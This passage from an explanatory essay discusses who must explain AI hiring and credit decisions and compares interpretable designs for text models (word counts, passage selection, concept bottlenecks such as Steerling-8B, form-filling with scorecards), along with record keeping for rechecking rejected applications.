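Workday argues, much as SCHUFA told OQ, that its customer makes the decision. Many laws accept this and place the duty to explain on the customer. Article 86 of the AI Act places it on the organisation that uses the system, while the credit directive and American credit law place it on the lender. These organisations are the easiest for an applicant to find, but they often know the least about how the score was produced.

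Three companies may each hold part of the evidence about a hiring model's decision. The employer has the original CV, the advertisement and the cut-off. The software vendor has the prompt, the text after file conversion and the logs. The vendor may rent the model from a developer, which has the weights and may retire that version within months. If the logistics manager asks for an explanation after that, and the vendor won't share its records, the employer can truthfully say only that a supplier's software gave the manager 2.1 out of 5 and that it doesn't know why, which would probably not satisfy the CJEU.

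The solution in the SCHUFA case was to make the producer of the score responsible too. This works if the producer built the scoring system and holds all the evidence, as a traditional credit agency does. But a vendor that rents a model doesn't have the weights, so it can't hand them over. Neither ruling is likely to make the model's developer responsible for a hiring decision.

The employer, however, needs the weights least. Every sentence of the longer letter to the logistics manager depends on the exact text, the prompt, the settings and the ability to run the same version again. The vendor has most of these or can get them while the version is still available, and it can agree to share them before the employer signs the contract. Afterwards, an applicant may have to sue to find out what the software was asked, as the humanities grant holders did.

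## Can text systems be built so that their decisions can be checked?

Most methods for explaining a text model work on a model that has already been built. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong approach when a decision can seriously harm someone. She wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can read directly.

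She argues that an explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, nobody knows whether a particular case is in the other 10%. She adds that even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. For example, highlights on a photo of a husky looked almost the same whether they were meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute".

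People also make more mistakes with complicated systems. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Her last premise is that readable models need not be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences did about as well as COMPAS. Rudin expects this to be common, because when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is probably simple. So predictive multiplicity, which makes individual decisions look arbitrary, also makes it more likely that an accurate, readable model exists.

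However, Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for data that already has meaningful fields. One of her projects predicted failures in New York's electricity grid partly from free-text repair tickets. The best models were simple, but only after the team had repeatedly reworked its messy records into meaningful fields. A CV or a letter also has to be turned into such fields, and the four designs below do this in different ways.

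### Counting words

A word-count model is a scorecard with one field for each word in its vocabulary. The usual version gives less credit to words that occur in most texts, such as "the":

Score = b + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …, where tᵢ = (count of word i) × log(N / nᵢ)

N is the number of training texts, and nᵢ is the number that contain word i. The constant b and the weights w are set during training. Each word's contribution can be calculated exactly. A rejected applicant needs to check only the words in her CV, even though the vocabulary may contain tens of thousands.

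The drawback is that a word has the same weight wherever it appears. A model that adds up the effects of each word gives the review "not bad" a score of 0 (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.4) instead of 0.8. A developer can add a field for the pair, but every other phrase of this kind needs its own field too.

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared word-count models with fine-tuned language models on 22 collections of text. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights (F1, out of 100):

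| Task | Word counts | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting scientific abstracts by field | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| Judging sentences from film reviews | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| Sorting short questions by type | 68.7 | 96.1 |

Methods based on word counts work well when a few topic words indicate the answer, and badly when the answer depends on how the words fit together. Cunha and colleagues found that language models beat traditional methods by about 7% on average. But for the two models in the table, their 22 results average 74.8 and 86.1, a gap of 11 points. So Rudin's claim holds for some text tasks and clearly fails for others.

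A simple model is still worth trying first. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a classifier for harmful Polish text, reports scores of 0.911 for a transformer and 0.868 for word counts. Both did far worse on text from another source, scoring 0.496 and 0.462. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), word-count models beat a fine-tuned language model across six tasks, by 89.9% to 84.2%. But each word-count model was trained on examples of its own task, while a single language model handled all six tasks and had no training on some of them. An employer using word-count models would similarly need labelled applications for each kind of job.

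### Deciding from one passage

Another design uses two models. One reads the whole document and selects a passage, and the other decides from that passage alone. If the passage is "Left to care for father, 2021–2023" and the decision is "reject", the logistics manager knows that the deciding model never received her nine years of experience. Highlights on an ordinary model can't show what it ignored, because it receives the whole document.

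The closest evidence on accuracy in Rudin's paper comes from image networks that compare parts of a photo with typical examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and decide from the similarities. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. This approach may be harder to use with text. One sentence can show that a reviewer liked a film, but a fair judgement of a CV may need dates from one page and a qualification from another. The developer can allow longer passages, but a passage may then have to include most of the CV.

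Another problem can arise if the two models are trained together, because the selecting model reads the whole text and training rewards only right answers. Training could produce a code in which the selector picks the address line for candidates it would reject and the education line for the others. The second model would then receive only the address of a rejected candidate, even though the address was not the reason for the rejection. An auditor can check for this by showing recruiters only the selected passages and asking whether those passages support the decisions.

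### Concepts built into the model

A concept-bottleneck model rates a text on a set of named concepts and computes its output from those ratings. If the output is a weighted sum of the ratings, the second half of the model is a scorecard. The concepts are part of the model's computation from the start, whereas researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts in a model that has already been trained.

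In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a general language model of this kind with 8 billion weights. Its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the input, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how this works. Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before choosing a token, the model splits its final vector into labelled concepts k, unlabelled concepts u that it learned for itself, and a remainder ε. The score for token y is then an exact sum:

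Score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the list of output weights for that token. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts take part each time.

According to the technical report, concepts account for 87.6% of the output scores, or 89.3% after the model has learned to follow instructions. But these figures count labelled and unlabelled concepts together. If labelled concepts contribute 0.3 to the score for "reject", unlabelled concepts 1.4 and the remainder 0.2, concepts account for 89% of the score, but labelled concepts account for only 16%. The applicant would get an exact calculation, but most of its entries would have no label. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the network that produces the concept ratings is still a transformer.

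Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven general tests, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, with scores ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, which put Steerling at a disadvantage. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of tests and five other instruction-trained models averaged 45.4%. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer lowered performance slightly and that the loss did not grow with scale. These results don't measure how well the model would screen applications.

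The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which means that a rating carries information beyond the concept it is named after. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) used ratings for "is a 4" and "is a 5" to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The researchers chose a setting where these concepts were irrelevant, so the accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69% because a rating of 0.3 instead of 0.1 also reflects something about the digit's shape.

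Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make a model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicted "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". A "leadership" rating could encode an applicant's sex in the same way. Forcing every rating to be yes or no helps. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data where the concepts contained no information about the answer. Steerling-8B uses graded ratings. To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced some of them with the correct labels early in training, but phased this out before the end.

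### Filling in a form, then scoring it

In the fourth design, a language model reads the document and fills in a short list of fields, and an ordinary scorecard makes the decision. Suppose the logistics manager's CV reads:

> Logistics manager, 2015–2021 and 2023–2026. Ran two depots and a team of twelve. Left to care for father, 2021–2023.

The employer's scorecard starts everyone at 0.7 and uses four fields (all the numbers are invented):

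| Field | Value the model filled in | Points for each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in logistics | 9 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| Largest team managed | 2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Logistics certificates | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Years out of work | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Her total is 2.1, below the cut-off of 3. But the model recorded 2, the number of depots, instead of 12, the size of the team. When she points to the sentence in her CV, the employer changes the 2 to a 12, her score rises to 3.1, and a recruiter opens her application. Nobody has to rerun the language model or wonder whether different wording changed the score.

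She can't correct the record of her two years out of work, because it is accurate. But she can argue that caring for her father shouldn't count against her, and the employer can't deny that it lowered her score by exactly 0.6 points. She can also see that removing this penalty alone would have left her at 2.7, so the mistake about her team decided the outcome. This employer could supply everything on the court expert's list in the Austrian credit case except other people's scores.

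Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested the design at Amazon Web Services. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed ten yes/no fields for each task, filled them in for every text, and revised the list after seeing which cases the scorecard got wrong. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

| Task | Fields and scorecard | Language model alone | Word counts |
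|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 81.3 | 89.7 | 80.0 |
| Emotions in online comments | 41.0 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| Credit risk | 69.0 | 50.7 | 62.3 |

The strong credit result comes from an uneven comparison. The scorecard learned from 400 labelled cases, while the language model working alone had no training on the task and labelled most applicants as risky. The researchers had also converted the credit data from a table into text, and each test set had only 100 cases. The news result may better show how much performance the design loses when the language model can already do the task.

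Some of that loss comes from information that no field captures. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) got their best results by combining extracted fields with word counts and vectors from a language model, and did worse with any one of these alone. The employer's form has no field for the reason behind the gap, which might have persuaded a recruiter to ignore the gap.

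The language model still makes mistakes in this design, but they appear in the form, where people can find them more easily. If a model fills in each field correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 18% of applicants will have at least one mistake in a ten-field form. Asking the model to quote the source sentence for each value would make these mistakes quicker to spot.

Fields that require judgement are more worrying. If the form includes "shows leadership" and the model answers "no" more often for women, that bias will carry into the score even if the scorecard's arithmetic is correct. An employer who wants checkable decisions should therefore prefer fields such as team size, where the answer can be checked against the document. An auditor can also change only the name on a CV and see whether any field changes.

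### A purpose-built hiring model

A specialised model isn't necessarily readable. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares general language models with Match Score, a hiring model made by Eightfold, the company Kistler and Bhaumik are suing. All the authors work for Eightfold. They used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, and counted a candidate as successful after, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or a hire.

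| | Match Score | Best result from any general model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ranking (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race and sex combined | 0.906 | 0.773 |
| Impact ratio by sex | 0.933 | 0.997 |

Match Score ranks a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one 85% of the time. Training on hiring data plausibly helps, but Match Score had that training, while the general models had only a prompt. The outcomes may also favour Match Score if recruiters saw its scores when deciding whom to interview.

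The study doesn't support the case for readable models, because Match Score is proprietary and Eightfold doesn't present it as interpretable. But before any model scores a CV, Eightfold's software removes personal details and lists the candidate's skills. An applicant could check that list for missing skills in a minute if the company showed it to her.

The study also didn't include a word-count model or a scorecard, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a readable system would lose. Rudin proposes banning unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative is to make sellers report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The reporting requirement seems better suited to text, where the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 25 points, and it would at least force vendors to try readable models.

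### Keeping records and deciding again

An employer that prefers an ordinary language model can still build a process that lets people check its decisions. For every application, the software would save a single record at the time of the decision, because staff may not be able to reassemble the information later from separate systems. The record would contain the source file, the text and prompt the model received, the model's version, settings and output, and the cut-off. At 50 kilobytes each, the records of 100,000 applications would take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The employer should keep the records for at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

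The records are much less useful once the model is no longer available. An employer can store a copy of an open model indefinitely, but if it rents access to a model, it needs a contract that keeps that version available for as long as it keeps the records. This is a reason to choose a slightly weaker open model over a better one that the developer may withdraw in six months.

If an applicant asked, the employer would show her the text the model received and let her correct it. The software would then score the original and corrected texts ten times each with the old version of the model. At the GPT-4o prices Anzenberg and colleagues report, about $10.50 per thousand applications, the twenty runs would cost about 21 cents. The employer should publish in advance how it will act on the scores, for example by having a recruiter read any application whose corrected version scores above 3 in most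 runs.

If a model extracted the facts from an applicant's CV correctly but gave it the wrong score, rerunning the model won't help her, because it will probably produce the same score again. She needs a person to reconsider the application, preferably one who hasn't seen the score, since people tend to go along with a model's output. The employer may also want to limit corrections to facts it can verify. Otherwise, applicants could keep rewording their CVs until one version passed.

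Few rejected applicants will ask for any of this, but if the records exist, one complaint can help the others. If the logistics manager shows that the software confuses depots with teams, the employer can fix the fault and rescore all 10,000 applications for about $105.
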